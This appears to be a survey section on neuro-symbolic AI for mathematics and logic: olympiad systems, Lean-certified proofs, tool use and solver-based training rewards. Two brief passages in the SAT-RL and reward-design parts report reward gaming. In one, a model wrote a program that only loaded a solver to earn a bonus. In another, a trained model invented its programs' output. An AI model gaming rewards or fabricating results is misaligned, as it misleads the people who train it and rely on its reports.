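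The first two lines state the theorem. The next two introduce *m* as half of *a* and *n* as half of *b*. The last line gives *m* + *n* as half of the sum and calls a built-in procedure, `omega`, to check the arithmetic. If it gave *m* + *m* instead, Lean would reject the proof. Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine, Lean has a small program called the kernel that makes the final check, so a bug elsewhere in the software should not let a false proof through.

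Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. A language model suggests the next steps, and Lean checks whether they are valid and determines what remains to prove. AlphaProof trains the model with AlphaZero, the learning method behind DeepMind's programs for chess and Go, so each proof that Lean accepts improves the model. (The next section covers this kind of training.) People have written relatively little mathematics in Lean, so DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.

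At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

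The score was at silver-medal standard, but the conditions were easier than those for students. People translated the problems into formal language. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

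### Language models that write proofs in prose

A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Both were general language models that read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in prose, so nobody had to translate anything. They got full marks on five problems and failed on the sixth, a combinatorics problem. Google's system finished within the students' time limits.

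Formal systems did about as well that year. The start-up Harmonic also reached gold-medal standard with its system Aristotle. The system has three parts, according to *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025): a search for proofs in Lean, a language model that suggests intermediate results in ordinary language and then formalizes them, and a separate geometry solver. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* reports that Harmonic had first translated the problems into Lean. Harmonic posted formal proofs for five problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. AlphaGeometry2 solved the 2025 geometry problem in 20 seconds, this time from the English text, which Gemini translated.

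Chen reports that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 in 2026. Huawei's Celia also got full marks, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 students did. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline. RedNote said the rules forbade human help.

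RedNote and Huawei have published little about their methods. NVIDIA's entry provides better evidence because its developers released the models, the code and the submitted proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe the entry in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. The system used versions of the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra and worked entirely in prose, with no proof checker, outside tools or internet access. It scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff.

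| Year | System | Form of the proofs | Who translated the problems | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 | Formal | People | Minutes to three days per problem | 28 |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini | Prose | Nobody | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | 35 |
| 2025 | Aristotle | Formal | Harmonic | – | Gold standard |
| 2026 | Nemotron | Prose | Nobody | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | 30 |
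| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | – | – | By a deadline after the contest | 42 |

The change between 2024 and 2025 came from better language models, and it undermines the argument that reliable proofs of this difficulty need a symbolic component. It doesn't show that prose is a better medium than Lean, because the best formal systems improved just as quickly and also depend on language models. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI and to the system from Axiom Math, a company that works in Lean. According to InternetUA, Das said all four scored 42. The olympiad may no longer be hard enough to separate the two approaches.

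### Judging a proof without a proof checker

A system that writes proofs in prose has to judge them itself, because it can't rely on Lean to reject bad ones automatically. The Nemotron entry shows both how well this can work and where it fails.

For each problem, three versions of the model wrote 384 attempts in the first round. Two of the versions then judged every attempt eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the models revised the most promising attempts in response to the criticisms, for up to eight rounds. At the end, the system used 48 further judgments per proof to choose which one to submit.

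The official graders gave full marks for four problems and one point each for the other two, for a total of 30. At the deadline, the system's own judges had estimated about 32 points, and the whole excess came from the two problems the system had failed to solve. A separate jury of models, which Moshkov and colleagues used only after the contest, made the same mistake, and they suspect a "shared blind spot". If so, adding more judges of the same kind would not help, because voting cancels out only errors that differ between judges.

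An overestimate of two points in 42 is small, and these judges were good enough for a gold medal. But the contest has professional graders to catch whatever the judges miss. In research, a proof with a subtle gap could mislead other mathematicians for years. Harmonic emphasizes this difference in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, noting that nobody had to check Aristotle's proofs by hand.

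### The cost of formalization

Translation into formal language is a weak point in mathematics, as it is with logic puzzles. Chervonyi and colleagues had Gemini translate each geometry problem five times and combine the results, which gave correct translations for 33 of 44 problems. Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o on a wider range of contest problems. Fewer than 20% of its translations were usable as written, and people had to correct the rest. The contest problems also had to fit a geometric language much narrower than Lean.

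Later systems translate problems into Lean themselves. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that Axiom Math's AxiomProver takes a problem in ordinary language, writes it in Lean and then searches for a proof. In December 2025 it entered the Putnam, a very difficult contest for university students. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the time allowed.

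Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists what the proofs took. These are the figures for the first three problems:

| Problem | Time | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 minutes | 7 million | 652 |
| A2 | 185 minutes | 6 million | 556 |
| A3 | 165 minutes | 8 million | 1,333 |

Prose solutions to problems like these usually fill a page or two, so the Lean versions are far longer, but they didn't necessarily take more computation to find. Nemotron generated about 707 million tokens to reach its six olympiad submissions, and 2.31 billion by the time it stopped. The comparison is rough because the contests and the models were different. Still, a proof checker can save computation, since a search that can check immediately which steps are valid doesn't need dozens of judgments on every attempt.

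Lean has also begun to replace specialized geometry engines. AxiomProver used Lean to solve a Putnam problem about the centre of the circle through a triangle's corners. In the forum thread *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, Zhao (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that a geometry engine "is not a must-have". A dedicated engine is still much faster on problems that suit it, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem at the 2025 olympiad in 20 seconds. But it can't attempt the other five problems in the contest, which both Lean and prose can express.

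### Research theorems of 2026

In research, the usual arrangement in 2026 was to use a language model to help find a proof and Lean to certify it. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least ten years. Each had a Lean proof that anyone can recheck by computer, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a particular function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on one line. It implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Voss (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using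 Claude*, gives the length of the version written in Lean as 250,000 pages. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that its more than 175,000 modules, or separate files, passed formal checks that included two independent verifiers. Nobody could referee a text that long line by line, so the proof checker does a job that human referees could not.

The invariant subspace problem is at the opposite extreme in length. It concerns operators on a Hilbert space, which is an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space where lengths and angles still make sense. An operator is a rule that turns each vector into another, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space inside the whole one whose vectors all stay in it when the operator is applied. Every operator on a complex space of finite dimension two or higher has an invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians asked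 whether the same is true on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space for every operator that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor.

In December an internal Claude model constructed a counterexample, an operator whose only invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*). Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the company released it with a Lean version.

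These theorems are good evidence of what language models can contribute to mathematics, but weaker evidence about hybrid reasoning. In AlphaProof, Lean is part of the search and guides the model at every step. For the invariant subspace problem, Lean's well-documented role is verifying the finished proof. If that was its only role, Claude found the counterexample by end-to-end neural reasoning, and Lean made the result certain without helping to discover it. If Claude also tested ideas in Lean while searching for the counterexample, the discovery belongs partly to the hybrid approach. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) examined the finished proof and doesn't settle whether Claude did so.

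The audit shows what is left to check once Lean has accepted a proof. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from scratch and ran it through three separately written kernels, in case one had a bug. It confirmed that the proof contained no placeholders for missing steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

It also unfolded every definition in the theorem to make sure that the Lean statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles are not always defined. A Lean theorem about some Banach space could have passed all three kernels without proving anything new, so someone has to read the definitions.

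## Language models that call tools or are trained by solvers

A language model can work with a solver or code interpreter much more loosely than in the fixed pipelines described so far. The model may control when a program runs, or a solver may only grade the model's steps during training. The effects vary widely. In one 2026 experiment, giving a reasoning model access to Python lowered its score on contest mathematics from 66% to 58%. In another, a program that tracked deductions raised two small models' scores in the board game Clue from 24% and 30% to 96% and 100%, respectively. Researchers disagree about which of these systems are neuro-symbolic, and therefore about which approach deserves credit for recent progress.

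### The same model with and without tools

The simplest way to measure what a tool adds is to give one model the same problems with and without it.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
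| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Clue | GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 96% |
| Clue | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 100% |

In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three Qwen3 models did worse on BeyondAIME, a set of hard contest-style problems, when offered a Python interpreter. Qwen3-30B-Thinking lost eight points but averaged 0.00 calls per problem, so running code can't have caused the loss. The researchers think the prompt about tools disrupted the model's reasoning.

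In one example, the model called Python only at the very end. It was counting arrangements up to symmetry and had reached 75.625, which is impossible for a count. It then wrote a short program based on the same wrong assumptions. The program rounded the result down, and the model answered 75 when the correct answer was 88.

Training can teach a model to use Python earlier and better. Cheng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on solutions in which a larger model had used Python. Its score with Python on problems from HMMT, a contest for school students, rose from 58.3% to 69.6%, and reached 75.0% when they chose training problems that the larger model solved much more often with Python than without. These problems tend to be hard because of the computation they require. Python helps less with problems that depend on a conceptual insight.

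The training also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on BeyondAIME without Python from 54.3% to 34.1%, because the model kept writing programs and making up their output. Adding ordinary text solutions to the training data raised the score to 49.0%.

After further training with reinforcement learning, the 30-billion-parameter model reached 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, another school contest. *AgentMath* (2025) lists 85.0% for the original model without tools, but the difference between the two scores includes the effect of the extra training. AgentMath's tool-using model of the same size scored 86.4%, so training a model to use tools doesn't guarantee a large gain.

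Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many fields. R&D World (2026) took four models' scores on it, with and without tools, from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published. All four models did better with tools, by 5.5 to 10.8 points, and the model with the highest score without tools gained least. These gains are weak evidence about symbolic reasoning. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, that model's tools included web search as well as code execution, so some of its gain may have come from looking up facts rather than using a solver.

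The Clue experiment is much more about deduction. Six players try to work out which suspect, weapon and room are on three hidden cards. A player suggests a combination, and another player who holds any of those cards must privately show one. Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026), in *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning*, had language models play six games unaided and six in which every player had a table showing whether each card was, wasn't or might be in each player's hand. The scores above are the average share of the hidden cards that players named correctly. No unaided player named all three, but 34 of the 36 players with the table did.

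An ordinary program updated the table every turn, so the models never had to decide when to call it. Once only one possibility remained for each hidden card, the program put the solution in the prompt. The models still chose what to ask, but the program could do nearly all the deduction.

In six more games, only two of the six players had the table, yet the other four also averaged about 90%. Those four may have learned from the public suggestions of the two who had it, so the table's effect on a single player's reasoning is hard to isolate.

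Tools should help most with long mechanical procedures, such as the larger Towers of Hanoi puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, where the model can write a short program and have an interpreter generate every move.

### Exact solvers on a Raspberry Pi

A model may fail to call a solver that would give the exact answer, or may call it incorrectly. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, avoided this by taking the choice away from the model. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer, they ran the language model Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, alongside exact solvers for arithmetic, algebra and logic. A router handles each question before the language model sees it:

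1. It replaces the words and signs with 12 kinds of label. "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number.
2. Four finite automata, simple machines that read one label at a time and then accept or reject the sequence, test for logic, algebra, arithmetic and word problems.
3. The router sends logic, algebra and arithmetic to the matching solver, and everything else to the language model.

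A learning algorithm produced the automata using 40 labelled questions and Phi-4-mini's yes-or-no judgments about categories. The table compares the router with other ways of using the same language model.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens of reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% |
| Router, up to 30 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% |
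| Model writes a Python program | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% |
| Model calls the same solvers as tools | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% |
| Model alone, up to 30 tokens | 48% | 40% | 53% | 8% | 37.3% |

The test set had only 100 questions, 25 of each of four kinds, and three of those kinds had a fixed format that suited one of the solvers. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the 40 training questions. A hand-written classifier also sorted all the test questions correctly, and Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the categories were easy to tell apart. Real users' questions would be harder to sort.

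More than half of the 40-point gap between the router and tool calling comes from word problems, which the router left to the language model. On these problems, the router's language model could reason for up to 512 tokens, while the tool-calling version had to reply with a single function call. On the fixed-format questions, which give a fairer comparison, the router scored 100% and tool calling about 77%. The tool-calling model often didn't call the logic solver, and it wrote malformed calls for algebra.

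Even that comparison may favor the router, which passed the whole problem to the solver. The model may not have been able to do so, since the study's list of tools describes the logic function as taking an "answer" and doesn't mention facts or rules.

Program-writing failed mainly on logic, where the model had to express the rules in Python without a ready-made logic engine. On word problems it came within about five points of the router. At its most accurate setting, the router used 141 milliwatt-hours of energy per question, compared with 95 for program-writing and 75 for tool calling. The solvers answered in 11 milliseconds or less, but each word problem took over two minutes.

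### A solver that is present only in training

A solver can also improve a language model during training without being used afterwards. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* applies this idea to logic puzzles. The model translates the clues into formulas, then writes each reasoning step in both English and logic. During training, the solver Z3 checks whether each step follows from the clues, contradicts anything, or adds something new. After training, the model still writes formulas, but no solver checks them.

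A step counts as new if it follows from the clues but not from the earlier steps alone. In the example of Ada the heron, "Ada is a bird" earns a reward the first time, but repeating it doesn't. "Ada stays at the sanctuary" would then be another new step. Without this condition, a model could collect rewards by repeating true statements. The full reward is

```
reward  = base + (0.5 + 0.5 · accuracy) · process
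base    = 0.15 · parsed + 0.10 · format + 0.60 · accuracy
process = 0.40 · novelty + 0.30 · consistency − 0.15 · contradictions
```

where "parsed" means that a program could read the formulas, and "consistency" means that the steps agree with the final answer. If the translated clues contradict one another, the model gets only the base reward.

Each cell below gives two accuracies, the first after training with rewards that ignore the reasoning steps (the better of two versions) and the second after training with the solver's rewards. In Knights and Knaves, some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie.

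| Model | ZebraLogic | AR-LSAT | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% → 54.0% | 35.7% → 47.0% | 73.6% → 85.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% → 73.7% | 66.5% → 72.2% | 76.6% → 88.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% → 55.7% | 29.1% → 34.3% | 81.4% → 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% → 77.9% | 67.3% → 73.9% | 77.1% → 93.1% |

The solver's rewards helped in every case, by 5 to 16 points. Without the reward for new steps, three of the four models did worse on ZebraLogic than with rewards that ignored the steps, and Qwen3-1.7B fell to 19.3%. Logic-LM, which uses a solver to answer the puzzles, was far less effective with these models. It solved only 13% to 23% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, presumably because the models translated them badly.

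Part of the gain may come from shorter reasoning, which makes a model less likely to reach the 8,192-token limit before finishing. Qwen3-4B-Thinking needed an average of 22 steps for a correct solution with the full reward, compared with 35 when new steps earned nothing. The solver judged each step against the model's own translation of the clues, so it could sometimes have rewarded a valid deduction from a mistranslated clue.

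### A solver in training and in use

*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trains a model to use solvers well, and the finished model still calls them. Training starts with 1,260 synthetic problems paired with correct solver programs. Reinforcement learning then uses SAT-Bench, a set of yes-or-no puzzles that another team generated from logical formulas. Because the original formula is available, Z3 can check whether the model's translation is equivalent to it by testing whether any assignment of values makes one formula true and the other false.

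A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1. A faithful translation earns another point, and a readable answer and a working solver call each earn a small bonus. The baseline is ReTool, which trains a model to run code but doesn't reward it for using solvers or translating faithfully. All results below are for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training | SAT-Bench | Enigmata (other puzzles) | AIME 2025 |
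|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 33.9% | 86.7% |
| ReTool | 83.5% | 47.9% | – |
| SAT-RL | 97.2% | 59.9% | 88.3% |

SAT-RL beat ReTool by 14 points on the training benchmark and 12 on unfamiliar puzzles. The untrained model's 14.1% is a poor baseline, because fewer than a fifth of its answers were in the required format. SAT-RL raised the AIME score by less than two points, which suggests that the method mostly helps with puzzles that suit a solver. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower than the trained model on SAT-Bench (93.0%) but higher on Enigmata (72.5%).

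Rewarding faithful translation addresses the main weakness of solver pipelines like LINC and Logic-LM. When Sun and Meel removed that reward, the share of faithful formulas fell from 94.0% to 80.6%, and accuracy fell to 91.2%. The model sometimes wrote a program that only loaded the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn the bonus for a working call.

The method is hard to apply to ordinary text, because it needs a correct formula for every training problem.

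### The dispute over credit

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus calls Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code "neurosymbolic" and a "massive vindication", based partly on leaked source code. One 3,167-line file contains if–then rules with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep, which Marcus compares to the symbolic AI of John McCarthy's generation. Marcus also counts AlphaProof and OpenAI's Code Interpreter as neurosymbolic, arguing that symbolic AI does an important part of the work when a model runs code.

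Belle and Marcus make the more general case for neuro-symbolic AI, which they describe as a "broad church". They argue that logical reasoning has to work the same way whatever symbols it uses. They conclude that a separate solver is unavoidable because language models often fail when a familiar problem changes slightly, and they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* as evidence. They also say that laboratories don't always acknowledge the symbolic tools in their products, which leads people to overestimate what the networks can do alone. But they don't regard hybrids as a complete solution, and they note that tools have produced mixed results because models don't reliably use them correctly.

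The claim that a separate solver is unavoidable now looks too strong. In the planning experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked without a planner and did almost as well when random strings replaced every name as it did with the original names. The complaint about acknowledgement is more convincing, because readers can easily mistake a score obtained with tools for a measure of the network alone.

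Critics of the broad view reply that "neuro-symbolic" excludes almost nothing if any program around a network counts. Even a chatbot that checks its output against a list of forbidden words would qualify. They also point out that the network decides which tools to call, and *A Technical Analysis for AI/ML Practitioners* describes Claude Code's main loop this way. Some critics accuse Marcus of retreating from the stronger claim that language models are the wrong approach. That seems a little unfair, since Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many.

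The if–then rules are weak evidence for Marcus's explanation of Claude Code's success. Most large programs contain many such rules, so their presence doesn't show that they do any of the reasoning. A proper test would run the same model with and without them, but Marcus reports no such test. There is much better evidence that running code helps, such as Symbolica's results on ARC-AGI-2.

### The bitter lesson and the changing role of symbols

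The best-known argument against hybrids is "The bitter lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It argues that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods that use more computation for search and learning keep overtaking those systems. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Sutton says the lesson still applies and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

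This argument is strongest against systems with a lot of built-in knowledge about one task, such as NS-DR, which had hand-written logic for collisions that Aloe did without. It has much less force against a Python interpreter, which contains no knowledge of the problem the model is solving. Search is also a classic symbolic method, and Sutton's essay recommends it. A solver that generates rewards even fits the lesson fairly well, because it turns extra computation into training signal without anyone writing out the reasoning.

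*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Jun Sun, 2026) offers a different explanation for why networks need less symbolic help than before. Every model of the world leaves things out, and in Sun's view explicit reasoning compensates for the missing information. For example, a traffic light reduces a complicated junction to three signals that a driver can reason from. Self-driving cars with a detailed picture of the whole junction might not need the light. Explicit reasoning should therefore matter less inside the machine as models become more detailed. Pedestrians would still need the light, and people would similarly still need symbols to specify, check and regulate what machines do.

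The argument works well for common sense and perception. A network that has already learned that a broken wing is an injury doesn't need a separate rule for it. The argument works less well for logic grids and satisfiability problems, where the text contains all the relevant information and the difficulty is in the search. Sun's essay includes no experiments, but using Lean to certify proofs that language models helped find is a good example of the role Sun predicts.

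### Narrow and broad definitions

Under a broad definition, a system is neuro-symbolic if its network works with any conventional program. A narrow definition, close to De Smet's, requires that an explicit logical component do part of the reasoning. The table applies both definitions to systems in use, regardless of how they were trained.

| System | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
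| Phi-4-mini with the router and solvers | Yes | Yes, for questions that go to the logic solver |
| Qwen3.5-9B after SAT-RL | Yes | Yes, when it calls a solver |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | Yes | Only if the code it runs does logical reasoning |
| MAKER, which voted on each Towers of Hanoi move | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-8B after training with solver rewards | No | No |

On the broad definition, Marcus is right that the industry has adopted the neuro-symbolic approach, since leading laboratories now routinely give their models tools. But MAKER's million correct moves then also count as a neuro-symbolic success, even though the language model did the reasoning. On the narrow definition, AlphaProof still counts as a success for hybrids, but much of the credit for Claude Code goes to its language model.

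If symbolic tools used in training also counted, the last row would change, because a solver helped train the network. Any language model trained with rewards from a proof checker would also count as neuro-symbolic, even if it later answered entirely in prose.

The earlier sections require a symbolic component to carry out part of the reasoning by fixed rules, a definition that lies between these two. It includes a Python program that works through the cases of a puzzle, but not one that only formats the answer. The same product can therefore be neuro-symbolic on one question and end-to-end neural on the next. Qwen3-30B-Thinking had Python available throughout its test on BeyondAIME but almost never ran it, so its "with tools" score is effectively a second score for the network alone. Laboratories could prevent this confusion by reporting how often a model ran code and what the code did.
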